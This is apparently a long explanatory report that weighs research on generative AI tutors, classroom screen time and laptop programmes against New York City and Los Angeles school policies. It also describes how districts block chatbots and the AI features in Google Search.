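Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) ran the essay experiment that campaigners in New York cited. Participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Afterwards, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote a line from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. Only 55 university students and staff took part, or about 18 in each group if the groups were equal, and none were children. The experiment tested how well participants remembered their essays, not whether they had become worse writers or understood the subject less.

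*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a more favourable result among 211 American undergraduates. The students studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision, with or without AI. They then took tests without AI, immediately and a week later. Those who had used AI scored higher both times, although the gain was smaller after a week. The gain lasted for students who had asked the AI to explain things and faded for those who had it write for them.

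The difference between using AI for explanations and using it to write fits the Turkish result well, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the overall gain. Students were randomly assigned access to AI but chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic to begin with.

### Homework without supervision

Students outside a trial can use any chatbot they like, and many probably use one to get answers. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a survey in which 54% of college students in science and technology subjects used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut. In a poll that Axios cites, 55% of American teachers said students mostly used AI to avoid work.

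Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for effects of chatbot use in 3.2 million student interactions with ALEKS, an online maths program. They compared problems written in words, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when working unsupervised. On supervised tests of what they remembered, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

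When the odds of a correct answer fall by 25%, the share of correct answers falls by less. For example, if students previously got 80% of the text problems right, the odds were four to one. A 25% fall would make them three to one, so students would now get 75% right.

The researchers did not record who used a chatbot or randomly assign students to groups. But a general decline in maths, for example after the pandemic, should have affected both kinds of problem, so the gap between them is hard to explain without AI. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS and seems to have little reason to want this result. Rismanchian told FutureEd, an education think tank, that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

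### Children under 14

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University's AI Hub for Education updated the March review. They now list 52 papers with strong evidence about cause and effect, 42 of them on tools that students use. Only a few tested such tools on students in grades 6 to 8.

| Tool | Students | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor in a maths practice program, US | 6,997 in grades 6-8 | The same program without the tutor | No overall gain on a later test |
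| Google's Gemini in maths lessons, Sierra Leone | 1,423 in grades 7-8 | Ordinary lessons | 0.258 standard deviations higher in maths |
| Coursemojo reading and writing program, US (two studies) | 2,045 and 2,771 in grade 6 | Ordinary English lessons | About 8 and 10.5 points higher on state tests |
| GPT-4o chatbot with study prompts, Germany | 241 in grades 7-9 | ChatGPT without the prompts | No significant difference in knowledge |

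The American maths trial, by Oreopoulos and colleagues, is the largest. Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly and completed fewer questions. The tutor improved results only when the program required three correct answers in a row before students could move on, and then only on one item they had practised. The researchers found no gain on the broader measure of learning.

In a trial in Sierra Leone, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs towards goals the teacher had set, and the class discussed the work. Scores rose by the equivalent of moving an average student to about the 60th percentile. That gain reflects the combination of Gemini, pair work and discussion, and the last two might have raised scores without Gemini. Google, which makes Gemini, helped to run the trial.

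The Coursemojo studies are harder to interpret because researchers did not assign students to the program at random. Schools or teachers who choose new software may differ from those who don't. In the second study, students did no better on another widely used reading test, NWEA MAP. The German trial can't show whether AI helps, because every group used it.

None of the 52 papers tested a student-facing tool on children below fifth grade. The ALEKS study includes fifth-graders, but the loss of study time it reports was among older students. New York's ban begins at age two, so the Stanford collection has no direct evidence of benefit or harm for about the first eight years the ban covers.

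The collection draws mainly on one preprint server, and the Stanford team warns that it may miss work published elsewhere. It omits, for example, a trial in Ghana cited by De Simone and colleagues, in which students who used an AI maths tutor by phone for an hour a week made larger gains than those without it. A review of AI in primary maths, *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, describes one study in which primary pupils solved word problems better with a system built on ChatGPT. The reviewers call this evidence promising but too limited to generalise from.

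These studies also suggest why younger children might be at greater risk than teenagers. Younger children are still learning to notice when they don't understand something, so they may be less likely to question a chatbot's answer. A ten-year-old who reads a fluent explanation of long division may think she can now do it. This is plausible, but none of the studies tested it by comparing eight-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds using the same tool.

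Both districts still let teachers use AI, which may also affect children who don't use it themselves. In a trial in Türkiye involving 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12, Sungu and colleagues gave some teachers a GPT-4o assistant for a semester. Those teachers' students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Their average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. The teachers mostly used the AI's materials with little revision.

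An American trial found better results with Tutor CoPilot, which suggests what a human tutor might say next during a maths session. Students whose tutors had it were 4 to 14 percentage points more likely to master a topic, with the largest gains among students of less experienced tutors. AI can therefore still affect students who are banned from using it, and the effect depends partly on how well teachers check and adapt the material it produces.

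### Old models and new ones

Most of the best-known results involve models now several generations old. The Turkish and Nigerian trials used GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and the English note-taking trial used the older GPT-3.5. Many of the 2026 papers tested GPT-4o, and a few tested GPT-5. Walker and colleagues edited their report with models, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, that are newer than any named in their list of trials.

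Newer models make fewer mistakes in school maths, so a student who asks for an explanation is more likely to get a correct one. But they can also do more of a student's work. The graph problems in the ALEKS study were hard to enter into early chatbots, but a student can now photograph one and ask for the answer. The risk in the Turkish trial came from students letting AI do the thinking for them, and a more capable model does not remove that risk.

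There is little direct evidence on whether the choice of AI model affects learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined results from university studies, reports no significant difference between model versions. However, it compares only models much older than the current ones, and it uses a method that came under heavy criticism in autumn 2026.

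### Why the positive averages are unreliable

At least 39 meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, have examined AI in education, and all report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, examined 14 of them and found serious errors, according to The Hechinger Report's *An audit finds serious flaws in research on AI in education* (2026). Other researchers had cited those 14 papers more than 3,000 times. Sawchuk (2026) covered the audit for Education Week in early November in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*.

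The meta-analyses made some basic errors, such as including studies with impossible statistics or references to papers that did not exist. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions, so the extra teaching could explain the whole difference. Another study measured whether students felt less anxious after talking to a chatbot, not whether they had learned anything.

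O'Neill also found signs of publication bias, which occurs when positive results are more likely to reach a journal than disappointing ones. Two-thirds of the journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. In a larger study, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues re-examined 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and also found publication bias, which was severe, and extreme variation between studies.

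In April 2026, Springer Nature retracted one of the most widely shared papers, a meta-analysis of ChatGPT's effect on learning, because of "discrepancies in the meta-analysis", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). Williamson, who studies education technology at Edinburgh, describes a separate check by Lawson and colleagues in NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*. They found that in most of the studies behind two meta-analyses, including the retracted one, the ChatGPT group and the comparison group were not taught in otherwise similar ways.

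These criticisms leave open whether AI helps. Bartoš and colleagues think a positive effect is plausible, and O'Neill has begun his own meta-analysis, using only well-designed experiments. The preliminary average effect across 44 of them is roughly zero, but individual results range from very helpful to very harmful. Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, doubts that any single average could be useful. She compared it to asking whether maths education works, which depends on how it is taught.

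The Stanford team, whose funders include Google's charitable arm, collected 868 papers between October 2025 and June 2026. Of these, 201 had a suitable design and 32 met the team's standard. The team did not average results across studies. It concludes that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand something than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use has consistent effects.

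New York's policy page points families to a different report, the Brookings Institution's *A new direction for students in an AI world*. Its researchers called it a "premortem", an attempt to identify problems before they happen. They interviewed students, parents, teachers and technology experts in 50 countries and reviewed hundreds of articles. They concluded that the risks of generative AI for children currently outweigh the benefits but the damage is "fixable", according to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026).

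The Brookings report is useful for learning what people in many countries worry about, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI's harms outweigh its benefits. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praised its breadth but objected that it does not systematically weigh the evidence. A trial with 1,000 students should count for more than a parent's account of a distracted child.

### From "unproven" to a ban

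The evidence largely supports Mamdani's point that independent research has not yet shown benefits for elementary and middle school students. Google helped run the Sierra Leone trial, and the largest American trial found no overall gain. The Coursemojo studies could be an exception, depending on who paid for them, but they are weaker evidence because they were not randomised.

A lack of proven benefit is not evidence of harm. New York does not yet check whether the software it approves improves learning, so many other classroom products are unproven too. Anyone who supports a ban because the benefits are unproven also has to argue that harm is likely enough to justify it and that waiting has little downside.

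That argument is strongest for the youngest children. A six-year-old who is learning to write needs to practise forming sentences, and a one-year ban would not deprive her of any well-tested AI tool. The argument is weaker for a thirteen-year-old, since students that age gained in Sierra Leone. It is weaker still for the sixteen-year-olds Los Angeles also blocks, because most of the successful school trials involved teenagers.

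The research also supports some of New York's reasons better than others. New York City Public Schools warns that students may use generative AI to skip the thinking an assignment is meant to require. The Turkish and ALEKS results support this concern, but mainly for students older than those the ban covers. The district's other reason, that AI can interfere with human interaction in the early grades, is largely untested. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on how routine use of AI for learning affects students' social and emotional development.

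In the ALEKS data, students cut their study time when they worked unsupervised, so much of the harm may happen during homework, where a rule about classroom software may have little effect. A complete ban also prevents a district from running small, careful trials that could show whether a tool helps its younger students.

### From "tutors can work" to allowing AI

The positive results from Nigeria, Harvard and Sierra Leone all came from projects in which researchers or teachers had planned how students would use the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit, but the AI was designed by teachers and the students were much older than those covered by New York's ban. These results don't show that schools should give seventh-graders an ordinary chatbot and let them decide how to use it. In the Turkish trial, the closest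 test of that approach in a school, students learned less.

Success with one tool also does not carry over to another. In the American maths trial, even the same AI tutor had different effects depending on the program's rule for moving on. The evidence therefore supports allowing particular tools for particular tasks, with a later test without AI, more than it supports general permission or a permanent ban. New York's high school pilots are similar in that they use named tools for short periods, but none of the five products appears in the Stanford team's 52 papers.

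Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology offers many benefits for students with special needs and those learning English, and that schools "shouldn't throw that out". Some of these students can take part in a lesson only with a tool that reads aloud or translates, so the tool is valuable whether or not it raises their later test scores. New York recognises this in its exceptions. But if the aim is to teach these students to read English on their own, the tool needs to be tested like any other teaching tool. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on which students benefit most from AI or whether it widens the gaps between them.

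## What does research say about laptops and tablets in class?

Researchers have studied computers in schools for much longer than they have studied chatbots, but they have rarely asked how many minutes a day children should use computers. Giving every student a laptop has usually done little for test scores by itself, though some structured learning programs have raised them. Students who spend more time on devices tend to read less well, but the devices may not be the cause. No study seems to have tested the limits that New York City and Los Angeles chose.

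### A laptop for every student

In 2008, the Mooresville district in North Carolina began giving a laptop to every student from fourth grade up and trained teachers to use them in lessons. Test scores rose a lot, and the district drew national attention. Hull, an economist at the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, and a co-author later compared the change in Mooresville's scores with that in the rest of the state. After four to five years, maths scores had improved by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 56th or 57th percentile.

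Mooresville made no special gains in the first three years, and only the maths gain lasted, according to The Hechinger Report's *Putting an ed tech darling in context*. Hull thought her results were less positive than some earlier coverage because she had "a better control group", but her comparison can't separate the effect of the laptops from that of the teacher training.

Older reviews of laptop programmes were fairly positive. Two researchers who looked back over 15 years found significantly higher test scores, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How beneficial are 'one-to-one' laptop programs in schools?*. Another review found benefits when schools combined laptops with evidence-based maths and reading programmes, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Screen time at school*.

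The best long-run evidence comes from Peru, where schools were chosen at random to receive laptops. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024) followed 531 poor rural primary schools that took part in One Laptop per Child, a project to supply cheap, durable computers to children in developing countries. From 2009, the government gave every student in 296 of the schools a laptop with 39 applications and about 200 e-books, but no internet access. The other 235 were the comparison group, although some later received a smaller number of laptops.

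| Outcome | Schools with a laptop for every student, against the comparison schools |
|---|---|
| Second-grade maths and reading tests, 2009-2016 | No significant difference |
| Students moving up a grade each year | 1 percentage point fewer |
| Students finishing primary school on time | 2.2 percentage points fewer, but possibly by chance |
| Enrolment at university | No significant difference |
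| Skill in using these laptops | 0.40 standard deviations higher |
| Reasoning and other cognitive skills | No gain |

The researchers could rule out average gains above 0.05 standard deviations in second-grade maths and 0.03 in reading. They had tested many outcomes, so a few were likely to look significant by chance, and the fall in on-time completion was no longer significant after a correction for this. The team's later version, *Laptops in the Long Run* (2025), reports no significant effect on completing primary or secondary school.

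The results were disappointing partly because lessons hardly changed. The government planned a week of training for teachers, but those who had it became no better at using the technology and used the laptops little in class. The trial therefore shows the effect of handing out computers without changing how teachers teach.

The Peruvian study by Cueto and colleagues can't show what happens in an American classroom where students use Chromebooks for much of the day. Its students couldn't get distracted by YouTube, but they couldn't use online lessons either. Cueto and colleagues cite another study in Peru, which found that second-grade scores were 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations higher five years after schools got internet access. That study did not assign schools at random, so its result is less certain.

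### Reading on paper and on screens

People understand a text slightly better on paper than on a screen, according to four meta-analyses cited by Salmerón, Vargas and colleagues (2022) in *Relation between digital tool practices in the language arts classroom*. This may be because children associate screens with leisure and so read with less effort. Readers also overestimate their understanding more on screens than on paper, so a fifth-grader reading about volcanoes on a tablet might stop before she has understood the passage.

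The experiments behind these meta-analyses used single reading sessions. To see whether the pattern appeared in ordinary schooling, Salmerón and colleagues analysed 2017 results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US test, for nearly 300,000 students. The students also reported how long they used a device for English schoolwork on a typical school day. The table gives average reading scores on the test's 500-point scale.

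| Daily device time for English | Fourth grade | Eighth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes | 231 | 272 |
| About 30 minutes | 226 | 266 |
| About 1 hour | 222 | 266 |
| About 2 hours | 216 | 267 |
| About 3 hours | 206 | 262 |
| 4 hours or more | 192 | 251 |

Some of this gap reflects differences between the students. After the researchers adjusted for family income, disability, knowledge of English and other factors, each step down the table was associated with a score about 4 points lower in fourth grade and 2 points lower in eighth, or roughly 0.11 and 0.06 standard deviations.

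Scores also varied with the kind of work students did on the devices. Students scored slightly higher if their teachers had them use devices more often to research reading projects, and slightly lower if the class often used devices to practise separate skills, such as vocabulary.

The adjusted figures still don't show that devices made students worse readers. Suppose a fourth-grade teacher gives her weakest readers an hour a day on a reading program, and their average score rises from 190 to 200. The rest of the class hardly uses devices and averages 230. The program has helped, but a survey would show that the students who used it scored 30 points lower. Salmerón and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They adjusted for students' confidence in their reading, but they had no earlier test scores to show who was already behind.

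### Device time and distraction

The same problem affects the international evidence from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In the 2025 round, published this September, students in OECD countries reported using devices at school for an average of 1.7 hours a day for learning and 1.1 hours for leisure. OECD's *Student school life and beyond* compares these times with science scores, after adjusting for family background:

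- Students who used devices for learning for up to five hours a day scored higher than those who used them more and those who didn't use them at all.
- Students who used devices for leisure at school for up to an hour a day scored highest. Beyond an hour, scores fell as leisure time rose.

The OECD suggests that students who never used devices for learning may have scored lower because their schools had too few devices or were less prepared to teach with them. Their lack of screen time may have had little to do with it.

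Distraction is a more direct reason for concern. Across OECD countries, 28% of students said devices distracted their classmates in most or every science lesson. In Japan, Korea and the participating parts of mainland China, fewer than 10% said this. In more than two-thirds of the countries and regions with data, students who reported frequent distraction had lower science scores. Interruptions could plausibly make a lesson harder to follow, but students may also turn to their devices because they are bored or already lost.

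The question covered smartphones as well as school laptops, so it doesn't show how much of the distraction came from the kinds of devices the two districts have limited. In schools that banned phones, 27% of students reported distraction, compared with 32% in schools with neither a ban nor guidelines on using devices in particular subjects. But schools with such policies had similar or lower science scores in most countries. Perhaps schools with more serious problems are more likely to adopt a ban.

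Australia's education minister, Jason Clare, said PISA shows "the more kids are online, the more their results decline", and called for less screen time in schools, according to The Educator's *PISA 2025 results show ‘digital detox’ needed, says Jason Clare*. His description fits long leisure use but not moderate use for learning. OECD (2026) advised using digital tools carefully, in moderation and for clearly defined purposes.

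### Software that helped

In the 2012 PISA round, students who practised and drilled on school computers every day scored 63.5 points lower in reading than those who hardly ever did, even after adjustment for family background. On its own, that gap would be a reason for schools to stop using practice software.

Studies of particular programs, many of them for math, are more encouraging. Cueto and colleagues list 13 studies of learning platforms and describe the results as more positive than those from simply providing computers. Results were best when students used the software after school and got extra teaching time. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, a Cato Institute brief based on the laptop trial, says that gains from technology are often attributed to such structured programs and that much less is known about how to get similar gains in ordinary lessons.

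Students in these programs do assigned exercises at set times, while students with their own laptops may use them for anything from essays to games. Rebecca Silverman, an education researcher at Stanford, said in Scientific American's *Should schools limit kids' screen time?* that successful programs usually move systematically from easier skills to harder ones.

As in the Nigerian chatbot trial, the extra teaching time makes it hard to tell how much the software contributed. During the school day, software usually takes time from another activity, so it helps only if students learn more from it than from whatever it replaces.

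Time limits can leave little room for such software. *Scientific American* reported in the spring that Los Angeles students were told to spend about 90 minutes a week on i-Ready, a maths and English program. If that still applies, i-Ready alone would take up about 90 of the 100 minutes a week that the district now allows second- and third-graders.

### The paediatricians' statement

New York's policy page refers families to *Digital Ecosystems, Children, and Adolescents*, a January 2026 statement by the American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents 67,000 US paediatricians and other child specialists. Munzer, Parga-Belinkie and colleagues wrote it to replace the academy's earlier guidance on media. Its main argument is that parents can't manage children's use of digital media alone, because companies design many products to hold users' attention for as long as possible.

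The statement, summarised in American Academy of Pediatrics (2026), recommends that families draw up a media plan and consider the "5 Cs": the individual child, the content, whether the child uses media to calm down, what media use crowds out, and how the family communicates about it. It recommends that companies turn off autoplay by default and stop targeting advertising at minors. It also recommends that policymakers fund good children's media, invest in places such as libraries, and consider evidence-based school phone policies.

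The statement sets no general daily limit for school-age children. Libby Milkovich, one of its authors, said in an interview for *New AAP ‘Screen Time’ Recommendations Focus Less on Screens* (Coffey, 2026) that the academy's earlier limits had become "almost impossible" for parents. Coffey describes this as a break with a two-hour limit from 2016. But according to Seattle Children’s, Megan Moreno, who wrote the 2016 policy for older children, said at the time that the academy was already moving away from two hours because there was no evidence for a "one-size fits all approach".

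The academy still sets numerical limits for the youngest children. *Helping kids build healthy digital habits*, from the California children's hospital CHOC, lists them as no screens before 18 months and an hour a day of high-quality content from ages two to five. These limits are advice to families about the whole day, and they are less strict than New York's ban on individual screen time in 2-K and preschool.

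The statement therefore isn't an argument for or against a limit of 30 or 45 minutes in class. Milkovich told Coffey that she hoped the next version would include more about schools and individual devices. Another co-author, the Los Angeles paediatrician Cori Cross, advised on that district's screen-time resolution. Cross told Prothero (2026), in *Strict Screen-Time Limits?*, that videos were a useful addition to teaching. She was more concerned about young children having to do homework on a screen, often unsupervised. Only the Los Angeles limits cover such homework.

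### The evidence for particular limits

New York City Public Schools cites no study for the cutoff after second grade or for the 30- and 45-minute limits that follow. In March 2025, the American Academy of Pediatrics said there were no screen-time guidelines for schools. It had searched for advice from several US education organisations, and none recommended specific limits.

The NAEP results come closest to testing a 30-minute limit, but they don't support it over any other. Fourth-graders who used a device for about 30 minutes a day for English had lower average scores than those who used one for less time. The lowest category combined students who never used a device with those who used one for 25 minutes, so the results can't show whether a short session is worse than none. Among eighth-graders, average scores were almost the same at 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, so the results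 don't support a 45-minute limit. New York's limits apply to total use across all subjects, while the survey measured only use for English.

The Peruvian trial is more relevant to younger children because it included second-grade tests. Children with laptops did no better on those tests, but they didn't do clearly worse either. This suggests that a school may lose little by removing devices that add nothing to its teaching, but it doesn't show that 20 minutes on a good reading program would harm a seven-year-old.

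The Los Angeles school board's April resolution drew on research linking high screen time at ages 8 to 11 with lower cognitive scores and a greater risk of obesity, according to the Washington Examiner. But in most studies of this kind, "excessive" use means more than five or six hours of passive entertainment, the education researcher Elizabeth Keren-Kolb told *Scientific American*. That is very different from writing a paragraph on a laptop in class. Keren-Kolb and Silverman doubted that limiting total screen time would by itself help students learn.

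The two districts' limits look like judgements about how to balance a school day. They differ even for second-graders, and neither district has cited a study showing that its choice is better. In *Let's debate LA's screen time policy* (2026), the education analyst Mike Petrilli liked the return to books and paper but was unsure that anyone knew the right limits and worried that Los Angeles had gone too far.

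A district can reasonably limit device time without knowing the ideal amount, especially if children were using devices out of habit. The case would be stronger if researchers knew what the devices were replacing. In January 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics said in its *Guidance for schools on educational technology* that nobody had published research on how much classroom technology displaces other learning or social time. That displacement is New York's main reason for its limits. Los Angeles could supply some of the missing data, since its policy requires the district to track and report how long students spend on school devices.

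## Can a school district keep generative AI from its students?

A school district can block ChatGPT and other well-known chatbots on the devices and accounts it manages. It has less control over AI features inside software that schools already use, and almost none over what students do on their own phones and computers. This school year, the Los Angeles district has used a filter to block chatbots, and in November it found a way to remove Google's AI summaries from students' search results, but it can't stop a student from using Claude on a family laptop.

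### How a block works

Districts can combine four kinds of control.

| Control | What it does | Where it applies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network firewall | Refuses connections from the school's network to chosen sites | Any device on school wifi, including phones | Mobile data and home internet |
| Web filter on the device | Checks each site or app against a list and blocks chosen categories | District devices, including at home | Sites in the wrong category, and many AI features inside permitted sites |
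| Account settings | Turn services on or off for students' school accounts | Wherever a student uses a school account | Personal accounts, and AI features that have no switch |
| Approval of each application | Requires staff to check a product before schools use it | Software that schools choose | Features that a company adds later |

A firewall usually can't read the web pages that pass through it because websites encrypt them. It can detect that a student is connecting to Google, but not what is on the page. It can therefore block a chatbot that has its own web address, but not an AI summary above a list of search results. Software that runs in the student's browser can read the page and hide the summary.

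Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on its networks as well as its devices in 2022, but officials' descriptions of the 2026 block concern only the devices. The web filter on Chromebooks is a program called Lightspeed, according to Dale. Suppose a tenth-grader takes her district Chromebook home and types in Claude's address:

1. Lightspeed looks up the address in its list of websites and apps.
2. It finds Claude in the category for AI tools.
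3. The district has chosen to block that category for students, so the site doesn't load.

This works only if the site is in the right category. If a new company launches a "homework helper" that writes essays, the filter may list it under education or not list it at all. Students could then use it until someone categorised it correctly. A filter can also block harmless sites. It might put a science museum's page about how computers learn to recognise cats in the AI category, and a teacher would discover mid-lesson that her class couldn't open it.

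A district could stop most new AI sites by blocking everything its filter has not yet categorised, but this would also block many useful sites. Teachers would then need a quick way to get a site unblocked, and Los Angeles does not appear to have published a process for this for its AI block.

Douglas Le, then the interim chief information officer, told the school board's AI committee in September that Lightspeed also records students' screen time and app use on district devices "to the second". The district plans to show this data to families, teachers and the board. The data is mainly for enforcing the screen-time limits, but it could also help staff find AI sites that the filter has missed. For example, if 40 students in one school suddenly began using an unfamiliar site in the evenings, staff could check what it was.

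Account settings, by contrast, apply to the student's school account. In Google Workspace for Education, Google's package of accounts and software for schools, an administrator can turn off a whole service, such as "Search and Assistant", according to Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users*. Microsoft also lets administrators control services on school accounts, including its AI assistant, Copilot.

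These settings depend on which options the company offers and which it makes the default. In August 2026, Google added a Gemini tab to Classroom, its platform for setting and collecting schoolwork. Students could use the tab to make flashcards and quizzes, get help with maths and writing assignments, and generate images. Google turned the tab on by default for students of all ages, except in districts that had already turned off Gemini in Classroom.

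The tab reached only districts that had already given students the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, according to Education Week, but those districts didn't get the time they usually have to vet a new service. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, said this made the change hard for schools to manage. The change also shows the weakness of approving applications one at a time, because a district can approve a product in June without knowing what the company will add to it in August.

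### AI inside ordinary software

Victor Lee, an education professor at Stanford, thinks a district will find it very hard, and perhaps impossible, to switch off generative AI across all its schools. He told Klein that the technology is "entering into so much stuff" that it is hard to disentangle. Canva and PowerPoint use it to help students with pictures and slide layouts. Some translation apps and some programs that read text aloud also use it.

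Predictive text is an even harder case. Phones were suggesting the next word in a message long before ChatGPT, using an older kind of AI, and some now use generative AI. Lee explained that both kinds predict what comes next, but generative AI makes many more predictions, very quickly. When the word "tomorrow" pops up as a student types, neither she nor her teacher can tell which kind produced it.

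Suppose a sixth-grader in New York makes a slideshow about volcanoes. The software might correct her spelling, suggest a layout, finish her sentences and create a picture of an eruption. The picture maker is clearly generative AI. The spelling correction may not be, and whether the other two features are depends on how the company built them. If the company provides a switch for each feature, the district can turn off the picture maker and keep the rest. Otherwise it has to allow or block the whole program.

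Lee expects "weird, unexpected edge cases" in which a teacher, student or parent asks whether the rules cover a particular tool. New York has already had some edge cases, with several companies on its list of 38 barred products saying their software didn't contain the kind of AI the city prohibits.

Kelly Clancy, one of the New York parents who campaigned for a moratorium, told Klein that the conclusion that districts shouldn't try was "a lazy argument", and that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Some evidence for this comes from New York, where a few companies switched off their AI features and received permission to continue.

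Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies how technology affects families, also thinks districts can turn off the most problematic student-facing features. She pointed out that AI's effects on students are largely untested and that its reliance on data raises privacy concerns. But she would rather have individual schools or communities set the rules than a district as large as New York or Los Angeles, where families' views on technology differ. She said that "right now, we're just not even close" to safe products, and she hopes the moratoriums will produce ideas for building them.

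Lee is right that a complete separation is very difficult, but Clancy and Jones don't need one. Lee thinks that districts that say they are banning generative AI probably mean chatbots and tools that write an essay or solve a maths problem for the student. These tools also worry researchers most, since the harm in the Turkish maths trial came from a chatbot that gave students answers. Nobody has found similar harm from a suggested slide layout. Districts could avoid many edge cases by banning tools based on what they do for students, such as writing their sentences, instead of the technology behind them.

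### Google Search

Search is the most important example of embedded AI because so many students use it for schoolwork. Google's search engine has two AI features. AI Overview puts a summary above the results, and AI Mode is a chatbot that students can ask follow-up questions.

Testers from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, posed as children who wanted their homework done for them. The two features completed all 180 assignments they were given, according to the nonprofit's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*. Education Week reported that AI Mode showed none of the reluctance that other Gemini products sometimes show.

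Google called the testing "narrow and ambiguous", according to the technology news site TNW. The testers used consumer accounts, not school accounts, but Google confirmed that the AI works the same way for all users. The tests therefore give a fair idea of what a student could get from Google Search at school, although they didn't measure how often students ask for it.

On 3 November, Google announced that it would turn off search, Gemini and Gemini Notebook by default for all school students. The change is due to start in January, and administrators will have to turn on each tool they want. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, describes the plan as an "on/off" switch for AI. But schools that keep search cannot remove AI Overview and AI Mode from it, even if they turn off Gemini, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern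 Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026).

Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said that search and AI are "deeply integrated". Google's alternative is Guided Learning, which takes students through a problem in steps instead of giving a quick answer. It has begun a rollout in Classroom and planned a small US pilot in search for late November. Ross (2026), in *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, lists two settings for districts that turn search on, but advises them to confirm the details before making plans. Ross is an education technology consultant. With a third option that some districts already use, a district that wants to restrict AI has roughly these choices:

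| Choice | What students get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave search off | No Google Search on school accounts; Google Docs and Classroom still work | The district must find another search engine |
| Turn search on with AI summaries and open-ended chat | Google Search much as the public has it | Conflicts with a ban on generative AI |
| Turn search on with Guided Learning | Step-by-step help in place of open-ended chat | Still generative AI |
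| Turn search on and hide the AI with other software | Search results without summaries | Relies on a workaround that Google doesn't provide |

Guided Learning may be better for students than quick answers. In a trial in Sierra Leone, students who used it made gains in maths, but their teachers directed the lessons. The trial doesn't show what would happen when an eleven-year-old uses it alone to look up the causes of the First World War.

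Changing search engines is easier than leaving Google altogether, since students would keep their documents and assignments. But Ross warns that districts would have to check the new search engine's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their systems.

Los Angeles has chosen to hide AI search features, at least for now. It disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year but initially left the AI summaries in place. On Friday 13 November, parents from Schools Beyond Screens spoke at a meeting that the board's AI committee had added to its schedule. By the following Monday, the summaries had disappeared from searches on district devices, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*.

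The district did not formally announce this change. Schools Beyond Screens received videos from parents showing that the summaries had disappeared, and the district then confirmed the change to the group. The district later said it had temporarily suspended the summaries so that students' experience would be "age-appropriate and safe". It probably used another company's software to remove them, and it has not said how long the suspension will last.

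Other districts have also found ways to remove AI features from Google Search. Fairfax County, Virginia, developed plug-ins (small programs that run in the browser) to remove the summaries. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive that many of her colleagues had stopped students from conversing with the search chatbot. She complained that the summaries often contain errors and that finding them makes more work for students. Common Sense Media's statement that nobody can turn off the AI in Google Search is therefore true only of Google's own settings.

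These workarounds also weaken Google's claim that it can't separate search from AI. Search results are evidently still usable with the AI summary hidden, although hiding a summary is simpler than redesigning a search engine. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI and keep search. They worried that Google seemed to be "punishing schools for not using AI".

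Critics suspected that Google meant to punish schools. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce them (Ortutay, 2026, *Google will cut off search access for students at schools that reject*). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles committee, called Google's announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage" (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*). She didn't think it was a coincidence that the announcement came two months after the country's two largest districts restricted AI. Google says it is responding to schools that asked for more control.

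The timing alone doesn't prove a motive, and part of the plan is a concession. Google turned on Gemini in Classroom by default in August, and in November it promised to turn it off by default. That supports Clancy's view that pressure can change products. The rule on search shows that a district can have little influence when it depends on one supplier. But Los Angeles has alternatives. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," said Jack Kelanic, its chief information officer.

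### Phones and home computers

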